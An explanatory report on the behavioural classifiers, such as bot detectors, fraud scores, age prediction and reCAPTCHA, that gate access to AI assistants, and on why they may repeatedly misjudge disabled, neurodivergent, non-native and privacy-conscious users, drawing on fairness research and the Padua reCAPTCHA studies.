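# Behavioural classifiers around AI products and the users they misjudge

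## What judges a person's behaviour before and while they use an AI assistant?

A behavioural classifier is software that sorts people into categories, such as human or bot, adult or minor, honest or fraudulent, from how they act. It uses traces that people leave without meaning to, like the rhythm of their typing or the hours at which they log in, whereas a password or passport scan asks for proof, so the person knows they are being tested. Companies that run AI assistants (chat programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT) use both, often by running a classifier on everybody and demanding proof only from the people it flags. That demand, which may be for a solved puzzle, a selfie or an identity document, is a *fallback check*. *Gating* means using a classifier's result to block, limit, slow down or demand proof from someone.

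Most people pass these checks without noticing them. *Atypical users* are legitimate users whose behaviour, language or device differs from that of most people whose data was used to build the classifier. Four groups are the most likely to be atypical. Disabled people often use assistive technology, such as a screen reader that reads the page aloud or a switch that replaces the mouse and keyboard. Neurodivergent people, such as autistic and dyslexic people, may write or navigate in unusual patterns. Non-native speakers write in a second or third language. Privacy-conscious people hide the details websites use to recognise them, for instance with a VPN, which relays their traffic so that a site sees the VPN's network address instead of theirs.

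The groups overlap. A deaf person whose first language is a sign language may write English as a second language, and a blind person may use a VPN. The law treats the groups unequally. Disability law in the United States, the UK and the EU covers disabled people and many neurodivergent people. Discrimination law covers non-native speakers mostly through protections for race or national origin, and it gives no special status to people who simply prefer not to be tracked. Whether classifiers misjudge any of these groups more often than other people is an empirical question.

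### One user, from the first visit to an old account

Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web, can block someone the first time they open ChatGPT in a browser. This can happen before they type a word, so nothing they have done in the product can have caused it. OpenAI's help page *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* lists two possible reasons, a VPN or a network address from a "high-risk area", and suggests turning the VPN off, connecting from somewhere else or waiting. A milder response is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. For users who get them constantly, OpenAI's *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* recommends checking for a VPN and for "non-standard browser configurations" such as extensions.

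Other checks continue after the page loads. In July 2026 Cloudflare began offering its customers a tool that Elmore and Wolters describe in *Introducing Precursor*. A script in the page records pointer movement, keyboard activity and whether the page is visible, and sends the record back at intervals. It captures the timing of keystrokes but not which keys the person pressed. These measurements, called *behavioural biometrics*, help distinguish people from bots. A human hand moves the mouse in arcs around the wrist, overshoots, trembles slightly and takes a moment to react, whereas a crude bot moves the pointer in straight lines and clicks with perfect precision. The record accumulates over the whole session, so a bot cannot erase it by refreshing the page.

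A different concern at sign-up is that a "new" customer is an existing one collecting more free credit. In *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products*, the online payments company Stripe recommends analysing mouse movement, typing cadence and the timing of events at this point. Stripe says this catches more than a standard CAPTCHA and adds no step for the customer. People flagged by these checks may be unable to open an account.

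When the user pays, a risk scorer checks the payment for fraud, typically with a stolen card. In an example from Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a payment with a risk score of 92 falls into the "highest" risk level and Stripe blocks it, while payments of "elevated" risk go through by default. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* also describes sending payments with middling scores to a human reviewer or asking the payer for extra verification. If the system blocks an honest payment, the merchant can put the payer on an allow list, but this does not retry the payment, and the customer cannot make the change alone. Stripe is one example, and an AI company may well use another scorer.

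Once the user starts chatting, providers check conversations and accounts for misuse, including requests that break their rules, such as help with malware, and accounts that collect answers in bulk. A flag may lead to a refused answer, a usage limit or a closed account. Misuse detection is a borderline case of a behavioural classifier because much of what it examines is the content of requests. It becomes behavioural when its result is based on a pattern of use.

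Age prediction works on the longest timescale. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has used it to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on signals such as the topics and hours of use. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) states that the company defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident. That experience became a separate product in August 2026, when OpenAI began to enrol every under-18 it could detect (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an updated prediction can move an account from the adult version to the teen version, even if its owner gave a date of birth at the start. An adult can leave the teen version by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document.

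### Why companies run them

Some people abuse free access to AI products on a large scale. Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud* describes one user who opened more than 86,000 accounts at an AI company and never made a legitimate payment. A Stripe representative said in an interview published by Every that about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies using Stripe come from people opening multiple accounts to claim new-user credit. Fortune (2026) reported that free-trial abuse had more than doubled in six months. Every answer from an AI model uses expensive computing hardware, so a fake account costs an AI provider far more than it would cost a newspaper, for example. A Hacker News commenter who posts as MyNameIsNickT and says he works on integrity at OpenAI gives this as the main reason for ChatGPT's checks. He says they reserve limited hardware for real users, which lets OpenAI keep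 offering free and logged-out access. He adds that his team works to minimise false positives, but he gives no figure for them.

Age prediction is meant to protect children. A chatbot that will role-play a romance or discuss extreme dieting with an adult should not do so with a thirteen-year-old, who can type in a false birthday. OpenAI also had legal reasons to act. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, noted that the company had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025.

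If a provider dropped the classifiers but still wanted to keep out bots and protect minors, it would have to demand that everyone prove they are human and old enough, which is worse for most people, especially people who care about privacy.

Evidence of success from the companies that sell the classifiers needs some care. Fortune repeats the example of a Stripe client whose share of potential customers who went on to pay rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 after it blocked fraudulent accounts. Blocking fake accounts reduces the number of sign-ups, so the share would rise even if no more people paid. Blocking an honest person by mistake would also remove them from the count and make the result look slightly better.

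### From signal to score to decision

All of these classifiers share a basic design. Software first records raw signals, such as the pointer's position at a given millisecond and each key press and release. It then condenses these signals into *features*, numbers that summarise them. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, computed 17 such behavioural features, including the average length of a click, the number of events per second, the straightness of the cursor's path and the share of "teleport" clicks, which have no pointer movement leading up to them. A statistical model trained on labelled examples combines the features into a single number, the *risk score*.

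Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a model that estimates the probability that a human sent a request and converts it to a score from 1 to 99. A score of 1 means the request was almost certainly automated, 2 to 29 means "likely automated", and 30 or more means "likely human". (Fraud scores usually run the other way, with higher numbers meaning more suspicion.) The score has no effect until the site's operator writes a rule, such as showing a puzzle to every request that scores below 30. The score at which the operator starts to treat someone as suspect is called the *threshold*. Cloudflare advises its customers to start with a low threshold and raise it over time, according to the nature of the site and their "tolerance for false positives". Stripe describes the trade-off for card payments, where blocking more transactions stops more fraud but also rejects more honest customers' payments.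 The business has to make that choice whichever model it uses.

*BOTracle* (Kadel, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system that can postpone its decision, built for an online shop with about 40 million page visits a month. Simple rules first catch the obvious cases, such as a browser window less than 50 pixels wide or requests at perfectly regular intervals. If no rule applies, a model estimates the probability that the request came from a bot. If the model's confidence is below a set threshold, the system waits for more page visits, maps the visitor's path through the site and tries again.

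Classifiers also use missing signals. Choudhary and colleagues found that two features, the rate of mouse events and the share of teleport clicks, were enough to catch every AI agent in their tests, because the software that drives such agents clicks without producing the many small movements of a physical mouse. Another participant in the Hacker News thread, who says he wrote the first version of Google's equivalent, explains that a page may block typing until its check has loaded so that every legitimate visitor sends the data and the operator can treat missing data as a signal.

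The accuracy of that inference depends on the assumption about legitimate visitors. The human examples in Choudhary and colleagues' study came from recordings of people solving visual CAPTCHAs with a mouse. Kadel and colleagues had no sure way to know who was human, so they counted visits by the company's own employees as human and visits from cloud providers' addresses as bots. They acknowledged that some legitimate users browse through proxies or VPNs, but set them aside as a minority.

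### False positives and base rates

A *false positive* is a legitimate user whom the classifier wrongly flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of all legitimate users who are wrongly flagged. In the BOTracle study, the simple rules flagged 9 of 7,630 human requests, a very low rate of about 0.12%. However, this is a share of requests rather than people, and the humans were all staff of one firm.

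The share of innocent people among those a gate stops depends on both this rate and the *base rate*, the share of all users who really belong to the category the classifier looks for. Suppose 10,000 people sign up for an assistant and, to borrow Stripe's figure, 7% of them are abusers. If the classifier catches 90% of the 700 abusers and has a false-positive rate of 2% among the 9,300 honest users, it flags 630 abusers and 186 honest people, so about 23% of those it stops are innocent. If only 1% of users were abusers, the same classifier would flag 90 abusers and 198 honest people, so more than two thirds of those it stopped would be innocent.

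Base rates differ widely from gate to gate. Cloudflare estimates that bots make roughly 57% of all web requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026). So before the classifier weighs any evidence, a flag on an anonymous request has a better than even chance of being right, whereas a flag on a sign-up has about a one in fourteen chance.

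### How common bot detection is

The best recent count of websites that block automated browsers comes from *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026). In late February and early March 2026, the researchers visited the home pages of the 10,000 most popular websites with automated versions of Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. About 15% of sites blocked Chromium without a window, and about 7% blocked each of the other three. The researchers attributed the blocking to bot detection on 82% of the sites that blocked a browser. For most of these, they recognised a vendor's mark on the refusal page, and for the rest they inferred bot detection because the site refused some browsers and admitted others. Scripts that look for signs of automation are much more common than refusals, and ran on 46% of the sites where the researchers could record scripts.

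Much of this blocking relies on simple checks. When Chromium runs without a window, it sends the label "HeadlessChrome" in every request, and when the researchers deleted the label, 75% of the sites that responded let the browser in. Whether a site blocked the browsers depended most on the company that delivered its pages. Of the sites that Cloudflare served, 37% blocked at least one of the browsers, compared with 5% of those on Google's network.

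The study probably undercounted the checks that sites run on visitors, since it covered only home pages and could not detect checks that run on the sites' own servers. It also could not measure how often sites mistake people for bots, because every visitor was a machine calling from a data centre in Nuremberg. Gundelach and colleagues name a comparison with human visitors as a natural next step.

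## Why would an accurate classifier keep failing the same people?

A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate correctly clears 99 of every 100 legitimate users. The rate is the same whether the errors fall on a different person each day or on one person every day. Several mechanisms can concentrate errors on the same people, even in a classifier with excellent overall accuracy.

### Missing and mislabelled examples

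The usual explanation is that the training data contain too few people of some kind. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018), a position paper from IBM's accessibility research group, describes how this leads to errors. Machine learning finds patterns that many examples share, but someone with a rare impairment may be one of a handful in the data, and developers often discard unusual records as "noise". Even when developers keep those records, they tend to prefer a simple model over one complicated enough to fit a few unusual cases, so the simple model predicts those cases poorly. More data sometimes helps. Trewin cites face-analysis systems that made far more errors on black women than on white men, and IBM reduced the gap in its own system roughly tenfold by balancing the training data.

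However, a shortage of training data from a group may matter less than people assume. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven public datasets covering subjects such as income, credit risk and skin conditions, removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and tested the models on data that still included that group. They measured the gap between groups in how often a model recognised people who merited the favourable outcome. For a gate, the equivalent is the gap in false-positive rates. Removing the group entirely widened the gap significantly in only two of eight comparisons. The larger increase was for women in an income dataset, from 8 to 21 percentage points.

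Wrong labels did far more damage than missing data. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened the gap as much as removing all the women had, and relabelling every high-earning woman widened it to 55 points. Bot detectors are vulnerable to this kind of error. Kadel and colleagues labelled visits from cloud providers' addresses as bots, so a customer whose VPN ran on rented cloud servers would have been mislabelled as a bot in their data.

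The finding on scarcity probably applies less well here. The features that predict a high income are likely to be similar for men and women, so a model trained only on men still works tolerably for women. For a blind person using a screen reader, the relationship between the features and what they predict changes, because a lack of mouse movement is normal for them but suspicious in someone who uses a mouse.

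### Rarity as suspicion

Some classifiers use no labels. *Anomaly detection*, also called outlier detection, models what most of the data look like and flags whatever fits worst. It suits fraud, where new tricks appear faster than anyone can label them, but because it looks for rare behaviour, it can flag people whose ordinary behaviour is rare. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) points out that "mainstream behavior" tends to follow the habits of the majority.

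*FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) describes a simulation in which two groups began at equal size. As the researchers shrank one group relative to the other, its members' anomaly scores rose and the detector flagged them more often. When analysts then train another classifier with the flagged cases as labels, the skew can reinforce itself.

The effect depends on the algorithm. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of true outliers and then altered one group. When they shrank it, isolation forest flagged its honest members more often. Isolation forest cuts the data at random and treats a point as suspicious if a few cuts separate it from the rest, which happens easily in a sparse group. Local outlier factor, which compares each point with its nearest neighbours, disadvantaged the larger group instead. But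 as the researchers split the altered group into more small subgroups, local outlier factor flagged more of its members, until it flagged no one in the other group.

Ding and colleagues stress that this can happen even when nothing is wrong with the data, because groups can naturally differ in how spread out or fragmented they are. However, they used simulated people, and companies seldom publish which detector they use. The study therefore supports a possible cause of error in classifiers around AI products, but doesn't show how often it occurs there.

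### Signals that stand in for something else

A classifier cannot measure intent, so it relies on *proxies*, measurable signals that usually accompany what the operator cares about. Trewin gives the example of an online job application test whose software treats a slow response as a sign of low skill. An applicant using a screen reader on a badly built page will be slow for a reason unrelated to skill. The proxy will penalise that applicant even if the employer never asks about disability.

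In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, "teleport" clicks, which occur without any pointer movement, revealed the AI agents. Pressing Enter on a link also makes the browser register such a click, so keyboard use can look like automation.

More training data does not necessarily stop a classifier from failing the same people. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) describe each person by a list of recorded features and point out that no procedure can tell apart two people with the same list. If a keyboard user and a bot match on everything the site records, the operator has to treat both alike until the site records something that differs between them.

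### Errors that produce no correction

An operator can learn from letting in an abuser, because the abuse shows up later, but it learns much less from turning away an honest person. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. A lender, for example, sees whether someone repays only if that person got a loan. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to medicine, where researchers have known since the 1980s that a test's measured accuracy is biased if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in some patients.

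Retraining alone does not remove the error. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), if the true outcomes for a group never appear in the data, the model's predictions for that group are extrapolated from everyone else. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which repeatedly retraining a model only on accepted people leaves it arbitrarily far from the right model.

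If a gate offers flagged users a fallback check such as a puzzle, an honest person who passes it supplies the missing label. This corrects the classifier only for people who can pass, and the trait that caused the flag may also make the puzzle harder. An operator's false-positive rate has a similar gap if it is calculated from users whose honesty the company later confirmed, because it leaves out those who gave up at the gate.

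### The threshold and whose costs it reflects

Operators can also accept errors deliberately. Suppose a score gives the probability *p* that a new account is abusive. Letting the account in costs the operator *p* times the cost of an abusive account, while stopping it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of losing an honest customer. Stopping it is the cheaper choice whenever *p* exceeds

cost of losing an honest customer ÷ (cost of losing an honest customer + cost of an abusive account).

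With invented numbers, if an abusive account wastes $9 of computing and an honest free user is worth $1 in expected revenue, the operator saves money on average by stopping anyone whose probability of abuse is above 10%. Some of the people it stops will be 89% likely to be honest. If the operator also counted $8 for the honest person's own loss, the threshold would rise to 50%, but it doesn't have to count that loss, and free users who leave cost it little. Such weights can vary widely. In criminal justice, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to flag a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly flagging someone else.

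A single cut-off can wrongly flag some groups far more often than others. In the following example, also invented, honest users' risk scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the operator sets the cut-off so that it wrongly flags 1% of typical users. Atypical users' scores have the same spread, but their average is half a standard deviation or a whole one closer to the cut-off. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and about two thirds of scores in a normal distribution lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The table also shows a looser and a stricter cut-off.

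| Typical users wrongly flagged | Group half a standard deviation nearer | Group one standard deviation nearer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Suppose the group one standard deviation nearer makes up 2% of honest users. At the middle cut-off, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 1.00% to about 1.16% (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 9.2%). An operator that watches only the average might reasonably attribute the rise to noise, but that 2% of users would receive about 16% of all wrongful flags.

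A stricter cut-off lowers everyone's risk but increases the ratio between the groups, from about 5 to 1 in the top row to about 18 to 1 in the bottom row. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

A group can also be wrongly flagged more often because its scores vary more, even if its average score is the same as everyone else's. If its scores are spread one and a half times as widely, the middle cut-off wrongly flags about 6% of its honest members. Comparing average scores would not reveal this.

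### The same person, visit after visit

Suppose 10,000 honest users each visit a site 20 times, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of visits. That makes 2,000 wrongful flags. If the errors are random, they fall on about 1,800 people. Most of them have to solve one extra puzzle, and only about ten have to solve three or more. If the errors instead come from a lasting trait that 1% of users share, 100 people receive all 2,000 flags, one on every visit. The false-positive rate is 1% in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether many people are occasionally inconvenienced or 100 people can never use the site normally.

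Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) measured how errors were distributed across speakers in software that verifies identity from voice. It called speakers whom the software repeatedly failed to recognise "goats". To remove other causes of error, the study compared only women, recorded on one type of microphone. Among the 39 speakers with at least five recordings each, scores depended on the speaker far more than chance would explain. The most goat-like quarter of speakers accounted for 75% of the failures to recognise a genuine speaker.

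The evidence that scores depend on the speaker is firmer than the 75% figure. The researchers set the system to miss 1% of genuine speakers and had 535 genuine trials, so that figure probably rests on about five errors or fewer. They also warned that something other than the voice, such as the type of phone a person used, might explain some of the differences. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012), a later paper on iris recognition, found that who counts as a goat depends on the system's settings as well as on the person. This is mildly encouraging for gates, because operators can change a gate's settings.

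Errors can also follow a person from one company to another. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. If three classifiers each wrongly block 1% of honest users, and their errors are independent, all three will block one honest user in a million. If the classifiers come from the same vendor and block the same people, all three will block one in a hundred, which makes the ratio 10,000. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio, but building different systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects.

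Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry is overstated, at least in hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. They accept that the argument changes if each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Gates work this way, since a website has no fixed number of places to fill, so the main objection doesn't apply to them. Their other point, that bias is easier to find and fix when many decisions depend on a single algorithm, does apply to gates.

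### Why equal treatment has no single measure

A natural remedy would be to require that the classifier work equally well for every group. But "equally well" has several meanings, and they can conflict. One is an equal false-positive rate, so that honest people in each group run the same risk of a wrongful flag. Another is equal *precision*, the share of flagged people who really are abusers, so that a flag is equally strong evidence against anyone. Chouldechova showed that an identity links the two for any classifier:

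false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here *b* is the group's base rate, and the miss rate is the share of its abusers whom the classifier does not catch. If two groups have different base rates, a classifier cannot have the same precision, false-positive rate and miss rate for both unless it makes no false positives.

In the earlier sign-up example, 7% of the group were abusers, and a 90% catch rate with a 2% false-positive rate gave a precision of about 77%. If a second group had only 1% abusers, reaching the same precision at the same catch rate would require a false-positive rate of about 0.27%. Keeping the false-positive rate at 2% would instead require catching about 670% of the group's abusers, which is impossible. If the base rates were closer, the two groups could have the same precision and false-positive rate, but only if the classifier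 missed a larger share of one group's abusers.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same probability of abuse in every group, honest people have the same average score in every group, and so do abusers. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is close to true.

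Both papers were prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high rating was equally accurate for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, and Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true when the rates differ like this.

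If VPN traffic contains a larger share of bots than other traffic, a score that is equally accurate for both will wrongly flag honest VPN users more often, and an operator can fairly say that it cannot equalise everything. To make the same argument about screen-reader users, for example, the operator would need a reason to believe that they commit more sign-up fraud than other people. If the base rates are the same, the theorem does not justify unequal errors.

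Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise false-positive rates, but it may do so by harming the group with the lower rate. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), where the groups' base rates were 50% and 30%, the adjustment raised the second group's false-positive rate to 26.9% to match the first.

### Why disability resists treatment as one group

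All these measures assume that someone can sort users into groups and count the errors in each. Trewin argues that this works worse for disability than for gender, race or age. Impairments differ in kind and severity, change over time and occur together, so no balanced sample can include enough of every combination. She adds that disabled people have good reason not to disclose their disability, citing a field experiment in which job applications that mentioned one received 26% fewer positive responses.

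Her example has 1,000 job applicants, 50 of them disabled, and a shortlist of 20. If one disabled person is shortlisted, the shortlist has the same proportion of disabled people as the applicant pool, and the process meets a group fairness criterion. Yet a timed online test may have eliminated all five applicants who used assistive technology.

Later writers make the same argument. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People with Disabilities?* (2021) calls disability "especially internally diverse" and criticises fairness methods that treat a protected category as uniform. Canada's voluntary national standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), has a similar basis. The Inclusive Design Research Centre, whose director chaired the standard's committee, says the standard is urgent because disabled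 people are diverse and AI systems are "designed to favour statistical averages".

The argument is persuasive about the category "disabled", but it does not rule out testing. A behavioural classifier works from keystrokes, clicks and timing, not diagnoses, so the useful groups for testing are people whose input looks alike. Someone with a spinal injury and someone with cerebral palsy may both use a switch and produce similar records. An operator can test the classifier separately on switch users, screen-reader users and voice-control users without knowing anyone's medical history. These tests will still miss people whose way of working is unique to them.

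The argument also doesn't show that any particular system fails. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) lists the disabilities that various types of AI might handle badly, but presents these as hypotheses that still needed data.

### What would count as evidence of a systematic burden

Complaints show that errors happen, and often why, but they are not enough to show that one group suffers more from them. Nobody knows how many similar users had no trouble, and people who have given up on a product may not complain.

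To show that a classifier misjudges a group more often, researchers need to compare its false-positive rates for atypical and typical users at the same threshold. Many claims under discrimination law also begin with such a comparison. They must know independently that the people were legitimate users, for instance because the researchers recruited them. They also need to report both rates, since 0.1% for typical users and 1.8% for atypical users calls for a different response than 5% and 26%.

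Repeated tests can show whether a person keeps being misjudged for a lasting reason or was just unlucky. Researchers can run the same people through the classifier many times and check whether the flags cluster, as Doddington and colleagues did with voices. They can also retrain the model on different samples of data, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) does to find predictions that change from one sample to the next. A wrongful flag that disappears in half of the retrained models is due in large part to chance, while one that appears in all of them is caused by something about that person's data.

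The best evidence of cause comes from changing one thing at a time, such as having the same person visit with and without a VPN, or with a mouse and then with a keyboard. This identifies the signal responsible, but estimating how many people it affects requires data from real traffic. A result from one kind of gate is a reason to test other kinds, but it may not hold for them because the signals, the threshold and the share of abusers may all differ.

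Findings of no difference need the same scrutiny, starting with sample size. If a classifier wrongly flags none of 30 switch users, the true rate could still be as high as about 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is higher than the rate for the most burdened group at the 1% cut-off in the invented example. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 switch users with no wrongful flags.

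## Are disabled people more often taken for bots?

In 2022, reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used bot check, mistook blind and low-vision people for bots more often than other users. Nobody seems to have measured this for most other disabled people. The best figures are for reCAPTCHA and come from survey websites rather than AI assistants. They show a clear burden in one version and conflicting results in another.

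### What assistive technology changes in the record

A blind person using a screen reader rarely touches the mouse and instead moves around the page with key commands, often by jumping from heading to heading. In *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), by the web accessibility organisation WebAIM, 67.8% of respondents named headings as the first thing they try when looking for something on a long page. The screen reader usually intercepts these keystrokes, so the site may receive no pointer movement or key presses before the click that opens a link.

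Sighted people who can't use a mouse often move through a page with the Tab key, so the site records key presses but no pointer movement. Switch-control software highlights the items in turn, and the person presses a switch when the highlight reaches the right one. A single click can take many seconds, and because the software sets the pace, the gaps between actions may be more regular than a mouse user's. With voice control, a person says the name of a button and the computer clicks it, often without a realistic pointer path. Dictated text can arrive a phrase at a time, much as a script would insert it.

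Tremor adds movement, overshoots and accidental clicks, which might help someone pass a check that looks for human irregularity. It might also count against them if a detector flags any cursor path that differs from most of its examples.

The rest of a screen-reader user's visit looks ordinary. Among WebAIM's respondents in 2026, 91% used Windows, 52% mainly used Chrome and 99.7% had JavaScript switched on. Little about their browsers would therefore lead a detector to single these people out, but their behaviour is more likely to.

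Training data can turn that difference into an error. Choudhary and colleagues simulated several kinds of bot, including one that sends no mouse, scroll or keyboard events. Their human examples were all mouse sessions without typing or scrolling, and the detector had separate features for the absence of each kind of event. A screen-reader user who sends the site almost no events would resemble the simulated bot more than any human in the data. This is a reason to expect errors, but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

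### From a checkbox to an invisible score

reCAPTCHA has two main versions. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, explain that both rely on a shared risk analysis of the browser, its cookies and the user's browsing history. Version 2 (v2) shows a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". Ticking it triggers a judgement based on much more than the tick. According to W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the consortium that writes web standards, the data include mouse movement, keyboard navigation, installed plugins and six months of Google cookies. People who seem trustworthy get a green tick. Others have to solve a picture puzzle, such as selecting every tile with a fire hydrant, or an audio alternative.

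reCAPTCHA v3, which Google released in late 2018, has no checkbox and never shows a puzzle. It gives the site a score between 0.0 (probably a bot) and 1.0 (probably human), and the site's owner decides how to use it. Someone whom v3 misjudges may just find that a form won't submit, whereas v2 would at least have shown them a test they could try to pass.

Both designs are still available. Google Cloud's *reCAPTCHA keys overview* lists a score-only key, a checkbox key and a key that shows a puzzle depending on a score threshold. In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Fraud Defense, and told existing customers that their setups would not change (Zhen, 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*).

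### Two studies from Padua

*A study on Accessibility of Google ReCAPTCHA Systems* (Gaggi, 2022), from the University of Padua, tested reCAPTCHA v2 and v3 on the same people. Participants took a five-page online survey with v3 on pages 1, 3 and 4 and v2 on pages 2 and 5. Anyone who failed three times could continue, which kept them in the data. Gaggi recruited through associations for people with visual impairments and through social media. Of the 479 participants, 194 had a visual impairment and 285 declared no disability. Of those with a visual impairment, 78% were blind or partially blind and nearly all the rest had low vision. The study counted people as unimpaired if glasses could correct their sight.

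On page 2, visually impaired participants failed v2 an average of 0.31 times, compared with 0.12 for other participants. That is about 60 failures among 194 people and 34 among 285, a difference too large to be due to chance. Gaggi also found that v2 favoured people who used a mouse and gave puzzles more often to visually impaired users, who rely more on the keyboard.

The paper's other figures suggest an even larger gap in who had to solve a puzzle at all. Gaggi reports that 77% of the 479 participants faced no puzzle and that only 27% of these had a visual impairment. The following calculation is not in the paper. About 369 people faced no puzzle, and about 100 of them had a visual impairment. So v2 challenged about 94 of the 194 visually impaired participants (49%) and about 16 of the other 285 (6%).

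The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, however. About 16 people without a visual impairment faced a puzzle, yet that group had about 34 failures, or two for every person challenged. The 94 or so visually impaired people who faced one had about 60 failures. Sighted people are unlikely to fail picture puzzles more often than blind people. Gaggi may have counted some failures that involved no puzzle, such as moving on without ticking the box, or the figures may cover different pages. Visually impaired people fared worse in both comparisons, but how much more often they were challenged is uncertain.

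Part of the gap may be unrelated to how people navigate, because v2 also favoured people logged in to Google. Of all participants, 7% failed on page 2 and 47% passed while logged in, and 10% failed and 36% passed while not logged in. So about 13% of logged-in participants failed, against 22% of the rest. The paper doesn't report whether visually impaired people were logged in less often, and it doesn't separate the effects of age or device, although 53% of participants answered on a smartphone, where hardly anyone uses a mouse.

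With v3, the pass rate was 99.42% and there was no longer a clear difference between the groups. Visually impaired users averaged fewer than 0.02 failures each per page, or fewer than four per page among 194 people. Everyone who passed scored 0.9, and Google recommends a threshold of 0.5, so a considerably stricter site would have admitted them too. On one page, 77% of participants didn't notice the check.

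This result rules out a gap in v3 nearly as large as the one in v2, at least for blind and low-vision people on that site. It can't rule out a small gap, since each group had only a handful of failures. It also doesn't show that v3 stops bots, because a check that let everybody in would treat the two groups equally too. Gaggi left that question to future work.

Two years earlier, Berton, Gaggi and colleagues at the same university had reached the opposite conclusion about v3 in *Are CAPTCHAs preventing robotic intrusion or accessibility for impaired users?* Their ten-page survey included several kinds of check. Failures among visually impaired respondents peaked at about 40% on one v3 page and rose again on another, while the sighted group had fewer failures and no such pattern. The team called v3 "even worse" than v2. Of the visually impaired respondents, 27.1% abandoned the survey, compared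 with 14.86% of the others.

| | Berton and colleagues (2020) | Gaggi (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Visually impaired participants | 177 | 194 |
| Other participants | 175 | 285 |
| Smartphones | Not considered | Used by 53% |
| v2 checkbox | Caused problems for visually impaired users | 0.31 failures per visually impaired user on page 2, 0.12 for others |
| v3 score | About 40% failures among visually impaired users on the worst page | Under 0.02 failures per visually impaired user on every page |

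Berton and colleagues suspected that page length caused the failures, because the two pages with the most failures asked more questions than the other v3 pages and so gave the algorithm more unusual behaviour to judge. But the later survey had v3 pages with three or four questions, one of which asked for written answers, and almost nobody failed them. Google may have changed the model between the two studies. The mix of people and devices also changed: 59% of Gaggi's participants were under 26, whereas 53% of the visually impaired respondents in the earlier study were over 45. Neither paper has enough evidence to separate these explanations. Results like these can go out of date whenever the vendor updates the model, and the later study is now more than four years old.

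### The dispute over invisible checks

In its note, W3C welcomes checks that ask nothing of the user, on the grounds that "functional non-interactive approaches pose no accessibility challenge". The word "functional" matters because these checks help only people whom the score judges correctly. W3C acknowledges that v3 lets each site decide how to respond to an unclear score, and worries that many sites will go back to the old puzzles out of habit.

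W3C published a full version of the note in 2019, but the 2021 text is still a draft, which W3C describes as work in progress and does not endorse. Sajka (2025), one of the note's editors, told colleagues it was "an active edit", although the group had made no recent changes. Work was delayed on the sections about current technology because the group had nobody who could update them.

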